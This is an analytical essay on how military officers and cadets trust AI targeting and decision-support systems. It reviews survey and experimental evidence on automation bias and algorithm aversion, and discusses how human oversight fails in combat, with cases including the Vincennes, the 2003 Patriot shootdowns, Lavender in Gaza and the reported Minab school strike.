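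The numbers are only an illustration, since real officers also care about the mission and about the family in the farmhouse. But the example shows why accountability and protection from blame can have opposite effects. An officer who must answer for a bad strike has a reason to check the evidence, and the protection of higher approval weakens that reason unless the approving commander sends weak recommendations back. Protection also moves the blame to the approving colonel, who may become more cautious than the officer.

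The evidence from service members covers only part of this argument. Salatino and colleagues measured the fall in the cadets' stated responsibility but did not test whether it made them more willing to follow the AI. Lushenko linked officers' trust to regulation and to their views on congressional approval, but he did not vary who would take the blame. The claim that approval from above makes officers more willing to rely on AI because it shields them from blame is therefore conjecture, as is the opposite claim that personal accountability deters them.

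*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* comes closer to testing the link, with an experiment on sharing money. Participants could involve an AI in deciding how much to give someone else, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Those who involved it also gave significantly less. The first finding is a correlation, and keeping money from a stranger is very different from approving a strike. But the correlation fits the idea that people use AI partly to lighten their own responsibility. If they do, greater use does not necessarily indicate greater trust.

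The Australian Army Research Centre describes pessimists among military ethicists who fear that a responsibility gap would weaken the average soldier's moral self-restraint. If they are right, an army that promised its officers protection from blame might get them to use an AI program more and question it less. The army could avoid some of that danger by protecting officers only from blame for faults they had no means of detecting, while still holding them responsible for the checks they could have made.

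## How trust differs by rank and country

Officers of different ages and ranks may not trust AI in combat equally. In November 2023, a month after surveying the war colleges, Lushenko gave his conjoint experiment to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains American university students to become officers. Nearly 500 cadets completed it, producing more than 4,000 ratings, according to his Modern War Institute summary.

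The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

Lushenko doubts that misplaced optimism explains this. He seems to reason that an optimist assumes a machine rarely makes mistakes, whereas these cadets knew a system was less precise and trusted it anyway. But the lowest level in the war-college version was "moderate" precision, and cadets may take that word to mean a more accurate machine than colonels do. If cadets took it to mean something close to the 95 percent that one senior officer demanded of strike systems, they were optimistic after all.

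The cadet survey had about five times as many respondents as the senior officers' survey, so its margins of error should be about 2.2 (√5) times smaller if ratings varied as much in both groups. The senior officers' average rating for systems under shared control had a margin of error of about ±.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the cadets' would be about ±.013. However, Lushenko's summary does not give the size of the gap between the two groups, and a larger sample is not necessarily more representative.

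### Cadets' views on human control and law

The summary also does not report how oversight affected the cadets' trust. Lushenko and Sparrow addressed cadets' views in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Armed Forces & Society, 2024). As Lushenko later described the findings, service members did not endorse handing decisions over to machines entirely, and their trust depended partly on whether the use of AI complied with domestic and international law.

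The senior officers held views similar to the cadets'. The two groups may therefore differ more in how much error they accept than in whether they want human control and legal limits. Lushenko's account of the article gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether regulation matters a great deal to cadets or only slightly.

In the Army War College podcast, Lushenko and colleagues discussed "minotaur warfare", in which machines direct human soldiers. Lushenko said cadets could be trained to trust and support it about as much as they already trusted AI in strategic decisions, which implies that they currently trust AI more in strategy than in command of troops. Senior officers seemed to trust AI less in strategy than in tactical command, since their trust fell when AI worked at the strategic level and they supported machine-directed tactical warfare most.

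Self-interest could explain the reversal, since a new lieutenant is more likely than a colonel to serve under a machine's direction. But the contrast is based on one spoken remark about the cadets, and Lushenko described no before-and-after measurements showing that training changes their trust.

### Why cadets might trust AI more

Lushenko calls the cadets "digital natives", people who have grown up with digital technology, but youth alone does not seem to produce trust in AI. He cites research that finds scepticism about AI in Generation Z, which he defines as people born between 1997 and 2007. Most of the cadets probably belonged to that generation, though they may have been unusual for it because they had chosen to train for the military.

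Even if growing up with computers increases trust, it may not improve judgement. In the podcast, Sparrow described two ways to tell the history of a technology. In one, people gain experience and discover that their early fears were silly. In the other, the fears were right, but people have grown so used to the technology that they no longer notice. He concluded that nobody should simply defer to digital natives. He also warned senior commanders that plans for introducing AI could go wrong if they assume younger people share their feelings about it. To find out whether cadets trust AI too much or colonels too little, researchers would have to compare each group's trust with how well a real system performs.

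Experience is another possible explanation. Senior officers have had decades to see equipment fail and intelligence prove false, which may make them less forgiving of a system that misidentifies targets. But combat experience alone may not matter much. In Macdonald and Schneider's drone survey, service in Iraq or Afghanistan made no significant difference to preferences.

Professional knowledge may matter more. In the podcast, Lushenko described an Army War College exercise with three groups of students. One planned without AI, another used AI to check for anything they had missed, and the third used it from the start to write a policy. He and his colleagues concluded that people need experience and expertise to recognise when AI output is wrong. Cadets have less of both. But this was a classroom exercise, and Lushenko did not report how much each group trusted the AI.

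A course on machine learning might increase a cadet's trust in AI by making them more comfortable with it, or reduce that trust by making them more aware of its faults. Cadets also take different courses. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in Defense One (2026) that the training of cadets in a study at West Point, the US Army's academy, was "probably not representative of the average military right now". ROTC cadets attend ordinary universities, so findings from West Point may not apply to them either.

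Professional norms might also explain some of the gap. Lushenko notes that military organisations encourage a conservative approach to new technology, especially when it threatens established missions. Trust varied only slightly by rank in his war-college sample, which he attributes to strong professional enculturation. If careers in the same institution make officers think alike, cadets' views on AI may move closer to those of current colonels as they advance.

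Comparing cadets with colonels cannot show whether generation, experience or professional norms explain a difference in trust, because colonels are older, more experienced and differently educated, and have spent longer in the institution. Researchers could learn more by following the same cadets for twenty years. If their trust fell as they rose in rank, experience or professional norms would be a likelier explanation than generation, though researchers would still have to account for changes in AI over that period.

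People's roles in an army may matter as well as their rank. Lushenko invited every US Army chaplain to take a survey about drone strikes that varied the targeting standards and whether the strikes took place in a declared theatre of war. He said in the podcast that the chaplains' views of whether strikes were legally and morally legitimate could differ widely, especially by theatre. They also sometimes considered a use of drones legitimate but supported it less strongly. The survey did not measure trust in AI, but it suggests that a lawyer's approval may not settle a service member's moral doubts.

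### Australian cadets and autonomous machines

In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt analysed a 2019 survey of officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* evidently describes the same survey, in which researchers asked 800 trainees how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots. Most were "unwilling" or "somewhat unwilling" when the robots had the greatest ability to think and act by themselves.

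The Australians and the American officers were both wary of machines that act alone, but the Australians seem to have been warier. The senior US officers rated even fully autonomous systems slightly above the midpoint of the scale on average. American cadets trusted AI more than those officers did, but the Australian trainees were mostly young too, so youth cannot explain both the cadets' higher trust and the Australians' wariness.

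The difference may come from the surveys' wording or timing rather than from nationality. The Australians said whether they would go into combat with the machine, while the Americans rated their trust in a technology that the Army used in an imaginary war. A cadet could trust a robot to work as designed and still not want to deploy beside it. The surveys also took place four years apart, and by late 2023 many students had used AI chatbots.

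Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) sound more positive in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, arguing that cadets at the same academy are open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. This fits the trainees' reluctance if human control is one of those conditions.

Their chapter also examines whether cadets would rather oversee a robot or carry out a mission themselves. A cadet may want a human to supervise the robot but not want to spend a career doing it. Galliott and colleagues also warn of moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgements because machines deprive them of practice. If that happened, supervisors would become worse at the judgements they are there to make.

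Galliott and Wyatt also wrote *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (2021), about how future Australian officers see the wider debate on autonomous weapons. All of these publications concern the same force, and some may use the same survey, so they do not independently confirm one another. They measured willingness to deploy and general opinion, which are related to trust but not the same.

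### British and South Korean studies

Lushenko cites a British study to suggest that his findings may hold in other countries. But that study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), was about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to take a person beyond normal physical or mental capabilities. The researchers held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel, who rated the importance and appropriateness of nine ethical principles.

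Some of these principles concern oversight, including transparency and accountability, ongoing review, and international law. The study therefore covered military personnel's views on oversight of a new technology, but it did not measure trust. Augmentation also raises different concerns from AI, because consent and bodily dignity matter much more when a soldier receives a drug or an implant than when a program recommends a target.

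The survey was also small. Even if Miron and colleagues had drawn their 43 respondents at random from a large force, the 95 percent margin of error for a result of 50 percent would have been about 15 percentage points:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{43}} \approx 0.15$$

A principle that half the sample considered important might thus have the support of anywhere between about 35 and 65 percent of the force.

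The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won’t Replace the General* (2025) examines the use of AI in British battlefield command. The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. They identified legal accountability as one of the main difficulties, along with technological limits and the involvement of private companies. Such interviews can show what worries experts, but not whether clearer accountability would make soldiers trust a system more.

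The South Korean study that Lushenko cites, by Lee and Zo (2017), examines how the country's armed forces assimilated group decision-support systems, which help several people reach a decision together. An organisation can adopt such software without its members trusting it. In his Modern War Institute summary, Lushenko says that studies of Australian and Korean soldiers do not specifically address trust in human-machine teaming and are more descriptive than experimental. They therefore cannot establish whether human control or regulation increases trust in those forces.

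### National law and incomparable questions

National policy seems unlikely to explain much of the difference between the Australian and American results. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* describes Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea as all accepting lethal autonomous weapons, provided the weapons are not designed for use against civilians or without meaningful human intervention.

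This grouping makes the countries look more alike than they are. The Pentagon's directive does not require human intervention in each attack. Australia, Britain and South Korea must review new weapons under a treaty, while the United States has no such treaty duty. These differences matter to government lawyers, but few first-year cadets are likely to know about them.

A more immediate problem is that the studies worded their questions differently. Researchers cannot convert an Australian's unwillingness to deploy with a robot, or a British officer's rating of an ethical principle, into a point on Lushenko's trust scale. To compare countries, they would have to survey soldiers of similar rank in each country, give them the same profiles, and translate terms such as "trust" carefully. Rosendorf and colleagues (2024), whom Lushenko cites, have already compared public opinion on autonomous weapons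 in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

Combat experience with AI may also matter more than nationality. Lushenko lists Ukraine and Gaza among the conflicts in which forces have used lethal autonomous weapons, but none of the samples described here came from the Ukrainian or Israeli armed forces. A drone operator who has watched a system find targets for months has evidence about its reliability that a cadet reading a hypothetical profile lacks. The operator might also know how often a supervisor actually checks the system, and might trust it more or less than the cadet.

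### Enlisted soldiers

These studies hardly cover enlisted soldiers, who operate many of the systems. Lushenko surveyed senior and future officers, and the Australian researchers surveyed trainee officers. Macdonald and Schneider probably came closer to covering enlisted troops, who often direct air strikes or help with targeting, but the drones in their survey were under human control.

Officers may have a particular reason to favour human oversight of AI systems, because the person supervising will often be an officer. Their support may therefore partly express confidence in their own profession. To a corporal who operates the system, human oversight may mean that a lieutenant with less experience of it can overrule both the corporal and the machine. Whether this increases the corporal's trust probably depends on how competent the lieutenant is.

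A survey could ask officers and enlisted soldiers to rate their trust in the same system under the operator's control, under a superior's control, and with no human control. If enlisted soldiers trusted it more only when the operator was in control, their trust would depend on keeping control themselves, and also requiring a superior's approval might do little to increase it.

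## From stated trust to actual reliance

Two soldiers who both rate a targeting program 4 out of 5 for trust may use it differently, one checking every recommendation and the other checking none. The rating covers the program as a whole, but on duty a soldier has to judge one recommendation at a time, often in a hurry and with some opinion of their own about what the screen shows.

Reliance also depends on how much people trust themselves, which surveys about AI seldom measure. An experienced observer may overrule a program they think is good because they trust their own judgment more. A new recruit may doubt the program but follow it anyway, having no better guide. To study reliance, researchers need a task that shows how people use advice, preferably one with a known right answer.

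### Two ways to get it wrong

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

If the farmhouse is a command post, the officer on night duty uses the program correctly by forwarding its recommendation, and not forwarding it would be algorithm aversion. If a family lives there, forwarding it would be automation bias.

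One mistake does not establish a bias, however. An officer who always follows a program that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes follow bad advice, but may still be making the best possible use of the program. "Automation bias" properly means relying on a system more than its accuracy and the importance of the task justify. Similarly, an officer who rejects a correct recommendation because the evidence looked thin may have acted sensibly. Researchers therefore need to observe many decisions, and have some idea of how good the system is, before they can say that people trust it too much or too little.

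Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when the officer overlooks an artillery battery that the program never marked. Errors of omission are harder to study because there is no recommendation to accept or reject.

Making a system more accurate does not necessarily reduce automation bias, because people who almost never see a system fail have little reason to keep checking it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

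A force also cannot judge its soldiers by automation bias alone, since a soldier who rejects all advice will never follow bad advice. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine, can also kill people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from their own combat system. The paper's experiment measured both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

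### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point took an online test in which they classified aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice questions with feedback and no time limit, each cadet classified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. These pictures were partly obscured. The last five were harder, and one of the three features could be completely hidden.

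After most answers, the cadet received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. A computer randomly chose whether the adviser was human or AI, whether the advice was right or wrong, and whether the cadet read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for such conditions or was still being tested and trained. In a ninth condition, the team could not be reached and the first answer stood.

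Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with civilians who had taken the same test in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They used only the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They had reasons to expect cadets to rely on the machine either more or less than civilians. Officers under pressure to act quickly might rely on it more, but cadets also study military technology and know they may one day depend on it in combat. In either case, they expected cadets to reject good advice less often.

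| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | .61 | .59 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The figures for wrong and right AI advice come from the five easier questions, where people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets made less than half as many automation bias errors as civilians (p < .001), but the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, contrary to the prediction about algorithm aversion.

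Cadets and civilians gave almost the same answers about trust but behaved differently, so a survey that relied on the overall trust score would have missed almost all of the difference between them. Stated trust also did not predict which individuals would follow wrong advice.

In the trust survey, civilians and cadets did differ on whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Civilians tended to agree that it is, by a margin of 26.6 percentage points, while cadets tended to disagree, by 6.9 points. Cadets were also more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and to call it dangerous. Combining such answers into a single score can hide the opinion that matters most for a particular decision, which here was probably the one about accuracy.

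### What the percentages are percentages of

Judging by the number of trials, the 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier questions with AI advice (516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians), including those on which the advice was right. If the AI was wrong on about half of these questions, as the random design implies, cadets followed wrong advice 20 of the roughly 258 times they received it, or 8 percent, and civilians 143 of roughly 796 times, or 18 percent.

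Kahn and colleagues estimated similar shares when they looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Their estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval, 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). Cadets still did better than civilians, but they accepted wrong advice about one time in twelve rather than one in twenty-five.

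With the same correction for algorithm aversion, about nine in ten answers in both groups would count as rejections on questions the AI got right. Young people are unlikely to distrust algorithms that much. The rate is probably so high because Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not change their answer after correct advice, apparently including people whose first answer was already correct. They acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

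Cadets may have been less averse to good advice than civilians. About one in ten people in each group changed their answer after correct AI advice. But the cadets were better at the task, so probably fewer of them started with a wrong answer. If so, those who did were more willing than their civilian counterparts to accept the correction. A better measure would count only cases in which the person and the adviser disagreed.

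### Skill, nationality and three years of AI

The civilians averaged 52 percent in practice, barely above the 50 percent that guessing between two possible answers would give. This suggests that many of them had not understood the task or were not paying attention. That is a problem for the comparison, because people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

Suppose a person is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the adviser is

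$$\frac{q(1-a)}{q(1-a)+a(1-q)}$$

This is greater than one half only when *q* is greater than *a*. People who want to be right as often as possible should therefore change their answer only if they think the adviser is better at the task than they are. If the adviser is right 70 percent of the time, a civilian who is right 52 percent of the time should switch and a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time should not. The civilian will follow more wrong advice than the cadet, even though neither is biased.

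Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained. This suggests that skill doesn't explain the whole gap, although five practice questions measure skill only roughly.

The cadets' restraint was also not specific to AI, since they changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 percent) as for an algorithm (6.5 percent). They changed them less often than civilians in every condition, so they may simply have been more reluctant to revise a decision. This reluctance helped in the test because the advice was wrong half the time, but it would cause many errors with a system that is right 95 percent of the time.

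The two groups differed in other ways. The cadets were American and 72 percent were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43 percent were men. The civilians also took the test three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much in that time. But they also attribute part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the spread of AI tools since 2022, so the three-year gap may have affected how people regarded an algorithm's advice even if it did not affect how well they identified aircraft.

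The experiment does not fully support the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), because it did not assign some cadets to training and others to none. Cadets differ from civilians in selection, motivation and much of their education, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. The test also could not detect errors of omission, because participants in the condition without advice had no chance to change their answers.

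### When an adviser has been tested

The result most relevant to oversight is that cadets changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained (8.5 percent of cases) than when they read that it was still undergoing both (4.6 percent, p < .001). With roughly 1,040 answers in each condition, that is about 88 changes against 48. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made no significant difference.

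The exact rates are uncertain. Kahn and colleagues' summary tables show cadets changing 14 percent of their answers after advice and civilians 23 percent, but the text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 8.5 and 4.6 percent belong with the lower set, so the true rates could be about twice as high. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, because if answers were counted the same way in both, cadets still changed theirs nearly twice as often for a tested adviser.

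The cadets' behaviour makes it more plausible that the senior officers in Lushenko's study valued regulation as evidence that a system works. One sentence about testing, with no mention of law, approval or blame, affected what some of the cadets did.

However, the experiment did not include a regulator or a commander. The cadets did not learn who had tested the adviser, what standard it had met or how often it had failed. A certificate from the Pentagon might influence them more than an anonymous sentence, or less if they doubted the Pentagon's procedures. The sentence also mentioned training as well as testing, so some cadets may have expected a better-trained analyst or algorithm to perform better even without testing.

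Kahn and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of "justified confidence", because cadets responded to evidence of reliability. But the computer chose right and wrong advice independently of the description, so the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the one described as untested. The cadets had no way of knowing this, so their confidence was reasonable, but it would have been correct only if the descriptions had reflected actual reliability. If a force certifies systems too easily, its certificates could increase reliance just as much as deserved ones.

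The response to testing does not seem to be limited to soldiers. In the full survey of 9,000 adults, people changed their answers more often for the adviser described as extensively tested, although the 702 civilians drawn from that survey hardly responded to the description.

### Decisions to strike and to shoot

Identifying aircraft on a screen involves no victims. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to the farmhouse case. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

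*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

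The Israelis preferred human advice, whereas the West Point cadets treated human and AI advice alike. The difference may come from the stakes, since the Israelis had to consider civilian deaths and the cadets did not. It might also come from experience, since by 2026 the Israeli public had read a great deal about AI targeting in Gaza, and some participants may have worked with such systems.

The Israeli result is hard to place in the table of right and wrong advice. Approving AI recommendations less often is a mistake only if they are as good as the human ones. People can also rely too much on both sources. If only half the strikes proposed by each source were justified, and personnel approved 80 percent of those from human analysts and 70 percent of those from the AI, they would be more sceptical of the AI but still approve too many of its targets. Comparing approval rates can therefore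 show which source people prefer, but not whether they rely on either too much unless the right answers are known.

The effect of detailed information suggests that at least part of the reluctance came from not being able to see why the system had chosen a target. The officer on night duty is in the same position. According to the abstract, features that explain the AI's recommendations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of them. If that holds in practice, explanations could help an officer check a recommendation as well as accept it. But the decisions were simulated, so nobody faced the consequences of a real strike. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the team's project as an "experimental survey".

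The Australian Army Research Centre published an experiment that measured decisions to shoot. In 2024, 81 trainee officers watched video clips of about 20 seconds each while controlling a simulated remote gun with a computer mouse. In the clips, a stranger carrying either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, approached friendly troops. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of an AI program that recognises objects, and these were correct in some clips and incorrect in others.

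Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly affected whether the trainees made the right decision. The researchers had told them that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. The trainees may also have preferred to trust their own eyes.

The trainees ignored the labels even though their own judgement was unreliable. In one series of clips, they were much more likely to decide correctly when the stranger had a rifle than when he had a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that in the clearer footage trainees were right about 93 percent of the time with the rifle but only 29 percent with the camera, which means they usually shot the man with the camera. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes, but it seems to have made little difference. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed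 a modest effect.

The Australian result raises a concern about a common form of oversight, telling operators that a system makes mistakes. This warning may prevent automation bias, but it could also make people disregard good advice. The study would have needed a second group that did not receive the warning to test whether it had that effect.

For *Algorithmic Stability*, the Washington think tank CSIS ran a series of crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. The games varied how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. They could therefore show how an enemy's AI affects decisions in a crisis between nuclear powers, but not whether officers rely on advice from their own AI. Reliance is the relevant question for the officers in Lushenko's "war room", and a game could test it by giving players AI recommendations that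 the organisers know to be sound or unsound.

### Soldiers with real machines

The US Army has begun to measure trust among soldiers who use AI weapons in exercises. The research is part of a Pentagon effort, begun in 2023, to develop measures of calibrated trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 114 soldiers at six events. Most were infantry or had an equivalent specialty, so the research probably covers some of the enlisted troops whom officer surveys leave out.

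The events ranged from a tabletop wargame with imagined robots to live firing. In one exercise, soldiers spent three weeks in mock battles by day and night. Eleven members of a platoon used an armed drone and filled in trust questionnaires before training, after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. Repeating the questionnaire can show when trust rises or falls. The researchers also put audio recorders and body cameras on soldiers, and used what they observed to build a virtual battlefield where they could measure how much soldiers relied on the weapons.

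Mezzacappa and colleagues wanted their questionnaire to have soldiers choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire, protecting a flank and avoiding friendly fire. Such choices are much closer to a soldier's experience than a question about trust in technology, but the answers were difficult to turn into a measure of trust. The team used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. One group concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and another how it compared with a soldier. A fourth made little sense, because positive questions about trust counted against it. The team concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust, and that some of its questions were confusing.

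Even so, the groups are at least consistent with soldiers judging a machine's reliability separately from how well it would replace a comrade.

Real equipment also fails in ways that a survey cannot reproduce. At the live firing, the researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success, to see how performance affected trust. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it adjusted its sights and completed a round of practice.

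Mezzacappa and colleagues describe their methods but do not report whether trust rose or fell, since they were still collecting and analysing data. Their virtual battlefield is the part most relevant to oversight, because it was meant to measure both how trust changes with a weapon's level of autonomy and how much soldiers rely on the weapon. If the researchers added a commander who approves some attacks, or a certificate for some weapons, they could test whether the preferences officers express in surveys affect what soldiers do.

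## Where human oversight breaks down in combat

Commanders who have to approve attacks usually have time to read the screen in an exercise, but in combat they may still have that authority and be unable to use it.

### What a supervisor needs

Suppose a program wrongly recommends a strike on a farmhouse, and a colonel, the last person who could stop it, has twenty minutes to decide. The colonel needs time to examine the recommendation, information from outside the program, and enough skill to judge what that information means. It might be a fresh drone picture or a word with a patrol that passed the house that afternoon. The colonel must also be free to refuse, which is hardly the case if headquarters treats every refusal as a delay, and the refusal must reach the aircraft. Elke Schwarz's conditions for supervision include time, information and training, but a colonel who has all three can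 still fail to stop the strike without authority or a working radio.

Combat can remove any of the conditions that human oversight depends on. Speed leaves less time to decide, and the independent check is usually dropped first, because the program's evidence is already on the screen and getting any other evidence takes a phone call. Stress makes even skilled people misread what is in front of them. A general who demands a fast pace discourages refusal without forbidding it. Jamming cuts the communications link, so a colonel supervising from elsewhere can no longer intervene.

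Volume works more gradually. Suppose three reviewers spend two minutes on each recommendation. In an hour they can check

$$\frac{3 \times 60}{2} = 90$$

recommendations. If 200 arrive, they can either leave 110 unchecked or divide their 180 minutes among all 200, which gives each recommendation 0.9 minutes, or 54 seconds. To keep up at two minutes each, the force would need seven reviewers.

Cutting review time from two minutes to 54 seconds may do more damage than it seems to, because it can make some checks impossible. If it takes 90 seconds to call up a recent image from another source, the reviewer no longer has time to do it. The log looks the same because the reviewer still reads the program's summary and clicks "approve".

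Additional reviewers help only if they use different sources. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one error in ten. If they work from separate sources and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same error only one time in a thousand (0.1³). If all three consult the same database and it is wrong, the third reviewer adds almost nothing.

Armed forces have been reducing the number of people involved in targeting. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which twenty people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand. Some of those two thousand would have caught mistakes, though that was probably not the job of most of them.

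### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, even though correct information about the plane was available on their own ship. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected this information under extreme stress.

The US Navy's investigators found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members were reporting that it was descending, as an attacker would. "Rejected" may be too strong a word for this, because people who misread a display have not decided to distrust it. The crew relied on the machine too little, but a survey of their trust in it the day before would probably not have predicted this.

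The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 made the opposite mistake, and the Army criticised them for trusting the system without question. But more scepticism might not have prevented the first shooting, in which the battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The crew also lacked their full communications equipment, which had not yet arrived, so they could not see the wider air traffic.

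That crew trusted the machine too much, but they also had little to check it against. If the warning had been correct, hesitating could have killed them. A crew that doubted the machine might have held fire and saved the Tornado, but they would have been guessing, with the same minute to decide and the same equipment missing.

### Two accounts of human review in Gaza

Israel has used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to propose targets in Gaza, and accounts conflict on how people checked those targets. According to Arab News, the Israeli outlet +972 reported that Lavender generated vast lists of targets with only cursory human checks. According to early reports, reviewers had only seconds for each decision, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 press report, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels Israel's commanders were willing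 to accept under their rules of engagement.

Kahn and colleagues make this point in a footnote and say the controversy is beyond the scope of their paper. Different people are to blame in the two accounts. If reviewers had only seconds, they had no real chance to judge, whatever they thought of the system. If commanders chose a permissive cut-off, they may have understood the system quite well and accepted its errors. For example, if a commander accepts anyone the program rates as at least 90 percent likely to be a combatant, and its ratings are accurate, up to 100 of every 1,000 people on the list will not be combatants. The commander would be deciding how many civilians to put at risk, which would not require anyone to trust the machine too much.

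Both accounts could also be partly true. A lower cut-off produces a longer list, which leaves less time to review each name. Without records of what reviewers looked at and how often they refused, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were careless, overloaded or following their rules.

### Drones that lose their operators in Ukraine

Jamming can cause a simpler failure by cutting the operator's link to a drone. The operator then cannot approve or stop an attack, even if the drone can still choose a target by itself, as some in Ukraine can.

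If the link to a drone fails, nobody supervises its attack, so nobody can trust it too much or too little at that point. A person decides to trust it earlier, when launching it knowing that the link may fail. That person can still exercise some judgement by considering how long the drone will be able to search and who else is in the area, since a minefield with no civilians in it is very different from a city.

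Ukrainian developers have strong military reasons to want drones that work under jamming, but at least one doubts how well such drones choose targets. Matviyuk, a developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate covers missed targets, which waste drones, but not misidentified ones, such as a petrol station mistaken for a fuel dump, which can kill bystanders. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that another danger seemed familiar to a Ukrainian developer after an American strike in Iran.

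### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182.

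No official finding has established what part AI played in the Minab school strike. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI. Unnamed officials involved in the investigation have told reporters that Maven recommended the site as a target and that some staff relied on the system too much. Nobody has shown that an AI system decided to attack a school, as The New Indian Express points out in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

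NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* attributes the strikes to reliance on AI, old data and a lack of human oversight. NDTV and The New Indian Express were both retelling a Bloomberg investigation, so their articles add no independent evidence. But in the Los Angeles Times's fuller account, officials describe an accumulation of small failures, of which reliance on AI was one.

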